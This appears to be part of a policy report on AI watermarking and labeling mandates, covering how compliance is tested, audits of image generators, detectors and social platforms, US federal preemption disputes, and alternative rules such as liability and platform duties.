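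A developer can game a watermark test by tuning the watermark to survive the alterations listed in the test and neglecting others. The EU code currently lets signatories choose their own benchmarks, and the developer usually controls the detector and its threshold. But a regulator can generate pictures through an ordinary account, alter them in unannounced ways and require one threshold for every check. The developer could then do little to game the test unless it wrote software to recognize the regulator.

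Labels are the hardest to game without anyone noticing. A company can print pale letters at the required height, but anyone who looks at the picture can see what it has done, and a regulator can add a rule about contrast.

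## Who checks compliance, and what have audits found?

Under the EU code of practice, companies do most of the testing themselves. Before a signatory releases an AI system, and regularly afterwards, it must test its marks and detectors in conditions that resemble real use. Until the AI Office endorses common benchmarks, signatories may test and report according to "internal benchmarks and industry best practices" (Bontcheva and colleagues). They may also bring in independent experts or test under a regulator's supervision, but they don't have to.

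Market surveillance authorities, mostly national bodies that also police product safety, judge whether a company has complied. If an authority makes a reasoned request, a signatory must describe its compliance process and give the authority access to its marks and detectors. The authority can therefore run its own tests, even on text watermarks whose detectors are closed to the public. Confidentiality rules protect any trade secrets, so the public may not see all the results.

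An authority that rejects a company's benchmark has no official one to use instead. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) points out that Article 50(2) doesn't define its four quality requirements in practical terms or explain how to measure them. Nemecek and colleagues add that Article 50 doesn't require a shared test protocol, an independent audit or a detector outside the company's control, and they warn that watermarking could become a "compliance ritual."

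Radio equipment gets more independent checks. In the United States, accredited laboratories test phones, Wi-Fi routers and other transmitters against published limits. Certification bodies review the results and later retest a sample of the products they approved. This works because engineers agree on how to measure a transmitter's power. Laboratories can't be accredited to test watermarks until there is similar agreement on how to measure them. The results would also go out of date sooner, because a company can change its watermarking software overnight.

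### Inspections and lawsuits

China checks compliance through safety assessments that companies file and through inspections, some of which found labeling failures at ByteDance. In a February 2026 article that Geopolitechs translated, Yu Yonghe of the Cyberspace Administration promised more inspections. Yu threatened strict treatment for platforms that "repeatedly refuse to rectify problems," which suggests that many companies will get a chance to fix their labels first.

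California relies on lawsuits by the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel, who can seek the daily $5,000 penalties and recover their legal costs if they win. A single violation that continued for a year would cost about $1.8 million, which could ruin a hobbyist but would be negligible for Google.

Hobbyists now face that risk because SB 1000 removed the threshold of a million monthly users. The bill became law on September 30, 2026, and took effect immediately, according to CalMatters (2026). It also removed the duty to offer a visible label, and it lets a provider send users to another company's detector instead of building its own, if the tool meets the law's requirements and users can easily find it.

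SB 1000 ends any earlier lawsuit over conduct that the new version allows. Suppose the state had sued a company in August for not having its own detector. The lawsuit could end if the company had been sending its users to a suitable third-party tool.

AI companies also have a small role in enforcement. Under the final version of SB 1000, a provider that learns a licensee has made unlawful changes can send the licensee a notice instead of ending the license. The licensee must then fix the system or stop using it. If it does neither, the provider must report it to the attorney general. But a provider that never asks what its licensees are doing may not learn of unlawful changes.

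Other states are adopting similar rules. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* reports that Utah's attorney general can add $2,500 to a penalty of $5,000 per violation per day, and that Washington State's law takes effect on February 1, 2027.

It is too early to judge enforcement of the EU's marking duty. The duty began covering older systems only on December 2, 2026, so any penalty involving them would be at most a few days old.

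### Do AI services mark their output?

Rijsbosch and colleagues' audit of 50 image generators predates the EU rules, so its results are a baseline rather than a list of violations. The researchers chose the services from Google searches, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, and made at least two pictures with each. One prompt was "A PhD student", and the other asked for a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then read each service's documentation and any available code, checked the pictures for metadata and ran the watermark detectors they could find.

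The researchers concluded that 19 of the services (38%) had adequate machine-readable marking. Calling it adequate is generous, because five of the 19 marked only some of their pictures. Twelve used metadata, which is easy to remove. However, the researchers had detectors for only two kinds of watermark, so they may have missed others.

Only four services (8%) automatically put a visible label on the deepfake. Another five made the label optional or left it off for paying customers. The 8% is a poor guide to how many companies would break the law today, because the labeling duty falls on deployers, who can add a label before publishing a deepfake.

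The closest thing to a repeat of the first audit came in September 2026, after the rules took effect. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, some of the same researchers made 17 realistic pictures and videos with ten popular tools. Fifteen files had a machine-readable mark, and the two without one both came from Luma. Nine of the ten tools therefore marked their output, a similar share to the first audit, where eight out of ten services with their own models did. The new test didn't check whether the smaller apps and websites, which had done far worse in the first audit, had improved.

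The researchers found both signed metadata and a watermark in only four of the 17 files: two from Google's Gemini, one from OpenAI and one from Runway. The other 13 may have contained watermarks the researchers could not detect, and older systems still had until December to comply. Three files from Kling AI and HappyHorse carried metadata in the "AIGC" format that China requires. C2PA's public checker returned an error for all three, so anyone relying on it alone would have missed that metadata.

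#### Testing the detectors

In August 2026, the publication Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for the required detectors at 13 companies large enough to fall under the original California law. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Only one of the detectors they found recognized every test image made with its own company's tool.

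When a detector is public, journalists can test a company's claims about it with few resources. In July 2026 Meta previewed a detector for its Muse Image generator and said it could identify pictures even after cropping. Reuters made 40 pictures with Muse Image, and the detector recognized all of them. After the reporters cropped the pictures to between a third and a half of their size, the detector missed 22 of the 40 (55%), according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes*. Meta replied that the detector was still a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal.

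Forty pictures are a small sample, but they are enough to expose a failure this large. A detector that found 95% of cropped pictures like these would almost never miss 22 of 40. Confirming that a detector is good takes many more pictures than showing that it is bad, so small independent tests are most useful for catching serious failures.

### Do platforms keep the marks and show labels?

Most people will never upload a suspicious picture to a detector, so they depend on social networks to read the marks and display labels. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections, public safety and other interests. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do this but doesn't make them compulsory. California's duties for platforms start in January 2027. Failing the tests below may therefore be legal, even if it breaks a platform's own promises.

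In October 2025, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested eight platforms with a video from OpenAI's Sora. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see. The same month, Indicator published the results of a larger test on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a repeat of that test in March 2026 with files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. *Drowning in AI Slop* then tested Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by posting its 17 files and checking for automatic labels after 24 hours.

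| Test | Material posted | Platforms | Labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on each platform | 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts | 5 | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos | 5 | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| *Drowning in AI Slop*, September 2026 | 59 uploads of 17 files | 4 | 36 (61%) |

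Labeling has probably improved, though the tests used different files and platforms. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images in March and 14 of 17 files in September. Also in September, YouTube labeled 5 of 8 files, TikTok 10 of 17, and X 7 of 17, the lowest rate.

Some of these labels are easy to miss because Instagram and YouTube put them only in a post's description, one or two clicks away. In a larger collection of public posts, the researchers found that Instagram hid 40% of its AI labels this way and YouTube hid 18%.

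The failures in March were more about coordination than technology. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*. But Instagram recognized some pictures from Meta AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta was using a different kind of metadata from the C2PA credentials it helps develop. Indicator also found that the result could depend on which device someone used to upload the file.

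#### What happens to the marks

Platforms also tend to remove the marks. In The Washington Post's test, all eight stripped the video's signed metadata, so a viewer who downloaded a copy could no longer check its origin.

The September 2026 test had more encouraging results. The researchers downloaded files from the platforms wherever they could and found that most of the metadata was gone, but Google's and OpenAI's tools could still detect the companies' own marks. This is good evidence for the EU code's two-layer requirement because it comes from files that had passed through real platforms rather than from a laboratory.

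TikTok consistently wrote its own AI labels into the files that people download, which helps the next platform detect them. The other platforms mostly didn't, so the label may disappear when someone downloads a labeled video from Instagram and posts it elsewhere.

### How much AI content has no label?

China has published by far the largest compliance figures. According to Yu's article, four months after the country's rules took effect, major AI services such as Doubao and DeepSeek had labeled more than 150 billion pieces of text, images, audio and video, and had given users more than a billion labeled files. Platforms including Douyin and Weibo had added prominent notices to more than 220 million items. Yu describes the figures as preliminary.

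These figures show that companies have installed the labeling software and use it on a large scale, but not what share of AI content is labeled. The 220 million notices would cover 88% of AI-generated items if the platforms carried 250 million such items in those months, but only 10% if they carried 2.2 billion.

Comparing the official figures with one another doesn't show how much AI content goes unlabeled. Most chatbot replies never reach social media, while one generated video can appear in thousands of posts. The unlabeled total is also the hardest number to collect, because platforms can't count AI content they don't recognize. Yu notes that China doesn't require platforms to detect it. If someone deletes the metadata and doesn't declare that the content is AI-generated, it may therefore go unnoticed.

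In August 2026, *Drowning in AI Slop* collected 10,722 public posts from four platforms and examined 500 of them by hand. Of these, 400 came from searches for words such as "war", "police" and "trump". The researchers judged 43 of the 400 to be deepfakes, and only 14 of those (33%) had a platform label. Because 43 is a small sample, the true labeled share of deepfakes among posts like these could be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. The deepfakes across all 500 posts had a median of 160,000 views, so unlabeled ones can reach a large audience.

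This method depends on people recognizing the fakes. At least two reviewers checked each post, and they agreed on whether it was a deepfake about 84% of the time before discussing their differences. They found no clear sign of AI in five posts that the platform had labeled as AI-generated. Such an audit is most likely to miss the most convincing fakes, which are also the ones where a label would be most useful.

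### What can outsiders check?

Anyone with an ordinary account can generate a picture, read its metadata, post it and see whether a label appears. They can also check whether a company offers a public detector and test it on cropped pictures and real photographs. California requires detectors to work through a programming interface, and the EU code lets researchers and journalists make unlimited requests, so they can run thousands of checks.

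Watermarks are much harder to verify without a public detector. The search for Claude's watermark, for example, was inconclusive. Outsiders can get a detector's scores and thresholds, and the results of a company's internal tests, only from the company or from an authority willing to publish them.

Platforms are only partly open to inspection. The Digital Services Act requires them to report their moderation decisions to a public database, but the database has no filter for labeling decisions. The platforms' official research interfaces also omit the labels, so the researchers had to collect posts with their own software. They could see which posts had labels, but not how many fakes the platforms had already removed.

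## Would another kind of rule do better?

Better audits wouldn't satisfy critics who think governments shouldn't prescribe the properties of AI outputs. Some of them would rather make companies manage their risks or pay for the harm they cause. Others object mainly to American states writing the rules.

### Objections in principle

Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed barriers. They prefer flexible "leashes," which require companies to keep managing the risks of their own systems. This is a good objection to China's metadata standard, which prescribes both the field and its values. A company with a better format must still use the prescribed one. The objection is weaker against the EU code, which lets a company replace the two layers of marking with anything it can prove works as well. But proving that is expensive, so most signatories will probably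 use the two layers.

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, warned that inconsistent state rules cost smaller businesses the most and could drive some services out of certain states (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimates that a federal override of such laws would leave the US Treasury roughly $600 billion better off by 2035 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate is of little use for judging what a small company spends on compliance.

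Legislators can reduce the burden while keeping the mandate. SB 1000, for example, lets a small provider rely on another company's detector. Small firms have a stronger complaint when governments demand the same information in different forms. A company that serves both markets needs signed metadata for Europe and the "AIGC" field for China. A common format might help it more than an exemption would.

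The human rights group WITNESS has warned since 2019 that systems for proving where a recording came from could expose the people who made it. An AI mark can expose a user even if it contains no name. California requires a unique identifier in each mark, and a company that keeps the right records could match it to a user's account. Police could then trace a satirical cartoon to its maker, much as printer dots can identify whoever printed a leaflet. California bars public detectors from revealing personal information in a mark, but that doesn't stop the police from demanding the company's records. A law could avoid most of this danger by requiring the mark to identify only the AI system, which is enough to show viewers that a picture is synthetic.

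Output mandates can also give a government control over speech, as China's refusal test does. In the United States, the federal government accuses the states of controlling speech this way, and civil liberties groups accuse the federal government of the same thing.

### The federal objection to altering "truthful outputs"

In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, President Trump argued that Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups (Federal Register, 2025). The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, including any that require models to "alter their truthful outputs" or compel disclosures that violate the First Amendment. A Justice Department task force would challenge state laws in court, and states with laws on the list would lose some broadband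 funding.

Trump also told the FTC to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts, or overrides, such laws. The FTC missed its March deadline, as Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) notes, but published a proposed policy statement in July. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) explains that the FTC assumes AI companies promise, at least implicitly, to pursue their users' objectives accurately. In its view, a company that secretly steers its model toward some other objective therefore deceives its customers, and a state law that requires this conflicts with federal law. A company can avoid the problem by disclosing its aims prominently enough to change what users expect.

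A group of State Attorneys General (2026) replied that models aren't inherently unbiased, so removing unlawful bias doesn't distort a neutral original. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, argued that complying with a state consumer protection law isn't deceptive and that the FTC has no power to preempt state laws. EFF and its allies (2026) objected that the FTC would become an "arbiter of which AI outputs are sufficiently accurate." This objection is a serious problem for the FTC's position, because if the danger is officials deciding which answers are acceptable, moving the decision from Colorado officials to federal ones doesn't remove it.

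The objection hardly applies to marks and labels. A watermark in the pixels doesn't make a picture less accurate, a text watermark should change the wording but not the facts, and a correct label adds a true statement. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, blocking illegal content raises no issue for the FTC, so most refusals to help with crimes also seem safe. A state would be more open to the objection if it made chatbots withhold accurate answers to factual questions. Labels are more vulnerable to the order's criterion on compelled disclosure, since a court has already blocked California's label requirement for political deepfakes.

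By late November 2026, the FTC's statement was still a proposal. The main federal attempts to override state AI laws had not produced a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado rewrote its law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI.

Under the order, the FCC must separately consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, said in December 2025 that it would begin (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). But its 90-day deadline runs from when the Commerce Department publishes its list, which the department had not done by April 24. At the end of September, states were still waiting for guidance on the broadband money (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press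 NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

An earlier FCC inquiry into obstacles to building networks also raised the possibility of preempting state AI laws. According to PYMNTS, the states replied that the relevant law covers companies that transmit information unchanged, whereas AI tools transform and generate it. The D.C. Circuit rejected the broadcast flag on similar grounds, so the FCC would probably need new authority from Congress.

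### Four alternatives

The alternatives also have problems with verifiability, robustness and gaming.

| Rule | Verifiability | Robustness | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Anyone can read one, but outsiders can't easily tell whether staff follow it | Editing a file has no effect on it, but the developer loses control of a downloaded model | Vague promises are easy to keep |
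| Liability for harm | A court decides, often years later | Survives any edit, if the victim can find someone to sue | A company can settle secretly or keep too little money to pay |
| Signed camera recordings | The signature is either valid or invalid | Many platforms remove the metadata | Someone can photograph a fake on a screen |
| Platform duties | Outsiders can post test files and request removals | Can cover content from any tool, but rarely private messages | A platform can hide its labels in menus |

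#### Published safety frameworks

California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The version introduced in July would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast, a revised outline would allow more protective state laws. Neither version appears to target marks or labels.

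These management-based rules can address hazards that tests of outputs would not reveal, such as the theft of a model's weights. But a developer could follow an excellent plan for preventing catastrophes and still have an image generator that produces unmarked deepfakes of a mayor.

Audits still need measurable standards. Schruers told the panel that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who has proposed a safety law, said Utah was considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

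#### Liability for harm

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but needn't prove that the manufacturer was careless. If a chatbot passes every refusal test and then gives advice that injures someone, the victim may still have a claim for compensation, which an output mandate would not provide.

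The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. Liability also works badly when a deepfake slightly misleads a million voters, because no single voter has suffered enough to sue.

#### Signing real recordings

Starting in 2028, California will require new cameras and phones to let users sign what they record. A signature can help a photographer when a politician dismisses a real picture as AI-generated, which no mark on AI content can do. This approach also doesn't depend on forgers using tools that mark their output.

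The difficulty is that for many years most genuine pictures will have no signature. Suppose an editor receives 500 real photographs and 500 fakes, and a fifth of the real ones are signed. The editor can verify those 100 by their signatures, but 400 of the remaining 900 pictures are also real. An editor who rejected everything unsigned would discard four-fifths of the real photographs, including those from witnesses who couldn't afford a new phone or were afraid to leave a record.

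#### Duties on platforms

Since May 2026, the federal Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. This includes AI-generated images, even if they came from a downloaded model and have no mark. The victim can check whether the image is gone.

But 48 hours is long enough for people to save and repost an image. A platform that wants to avoid trouble may also remove lawful images without checking the complaint, so regulators should measure wrongful removals as well as missed deadlines.

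### A cloned voice on the telephone

Suppose a scammer copies half a minute of a woman's speech from a public video, uses AI to clone her voice and phones her father. The voice says she has been arrested and needs $9,000.

An output mandate could stop voice-cloning scams before the call by requiring voice services to refuse to clone anyone who hasn't consented. A service could ask the speaker to read a random sentence aloud, which a scammer with an old video would find hard to fake. In 2025, Consumer Reports found that four of the six voice-cloning products it examined had no technical safeguard against cloning people without their consent. But a scammer could still use a downloaded model.

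A provenance mark would help much less. California and the EU require providers to mark synthetic audio, but the father's phone doesn't check for watermarks, and the telephone network's compression may damage them. If he recorded the call and the watermark survived, it might later lead the police to the service that generated the audio and to its account records. An audible label would work only if the scammer chose to include it.

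A safety framework would probably not apply. Voice models generally take far less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and a single fraud isn't the kind of catastrophe these laws address.

Caller ID authentication is the closest equivalent to a signed camera recording during a call. Large American phone companies have had to sign the caller's number since 2021, so that the receiving company can check it. The signature confirms the number but not the voice, and a scammer can rent a genuine number. The signature can also be wrong. In January 2024, a political consultant sent New Hampshire voters robocalls with a cloned voice of President Biden. The phone company Lingo Telecom gave the calls the highest level of authentication, although they displayed someone else's number. Lingo paid $1 million to settle the case, and the FCC fined the consultant $6 million.

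Phone companies distribute these calls, much as platforms distribute content. The FCC keeps a database where they must file their plans for stopping illegal robocalls, and 49 attorneys general want the FCC to strengthen it, according to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*. These plans are better suited to stopping a scammer who calls thousands of people than one who calls only one person. Since 2024, the FCC has also treated AI voices as "artificial" under the robocall law, so calls that use them generally require the recipient's consent. In October 2026, the FCC was considering a conservative group's request to loosen the rules for political robocalls, including those with AI voices, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

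After the call, the father could sue the scammer if anyone could find them. Suing the voice service would be difficult. Tennessee's ELVIS Act covers tools whose primary purpose is imitating people without authorization, which probably excludes a general voice service, and the EU's directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

The father would be better protected if he lived in Britain and paid by bank transfer. Since October 2024, British payment companies have usually had to refund victims of such scams up to £85,000, with the sender's and recipient's companies each paying half. The rule applies whatever voice model the scammer used, and it gives banks a reason to question a suspicious payment before sending it. It wouldn't help if the father handed cash to a courier.

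### Combining the rules

A legislature could combine a general duty to mark AI content with a threshold that expires after a few years, which would reduce the risk of locking in an old rule. A draft House bill would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Fiefia objected to such a provision because "three years is a lifetime in AI." A review date alone achieves little if the regulator misses it, as the FTC and the Commerce Department missed deadlines in Trump's order. An expiring threshold gives the regulator a reason to act, and the general duty would remain if the regulator let the threshold lapse.

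The threshold could also go in a technical standard that officials can revise without new legislation. Congress did this for loud advertisements, but the improved measure still took more than four years to become compulsory, so an AI law should set a deadline for adopting revisions. Schruers suggests using bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Large companies can afford to send more engineers to these bodies' meetings and might favor a test that their own watermarks pass, so a public regulator should choose the final number. For refusals, officials should be able to revise the numbers this easily, but not the list of forbidden subjects.

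A mandate could instead take effect only when the technology is ready. California's microstamping law, which was triggered by a certificate about patents, shows the danger of choosing the wrong test. A law requiring watermarks in AI images could take effect a year after a public laboratory found that watermarks from two unrelated companies passed a published benchmark. Requiring two watermarks would avoid making everyone dependent on Google. Companies might hold back a good watermark to delay the law, so the laboratory should also test academic designs and report by a fixed date.

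Liability could cover services whose output never reaches a social network. A court could presume that a voice service took reasonable care if it marked its audio and verified consent, while a service that did neither might have to pay part of the victim's loss. The presumption should end once the company learns that its safeguards no longer work.
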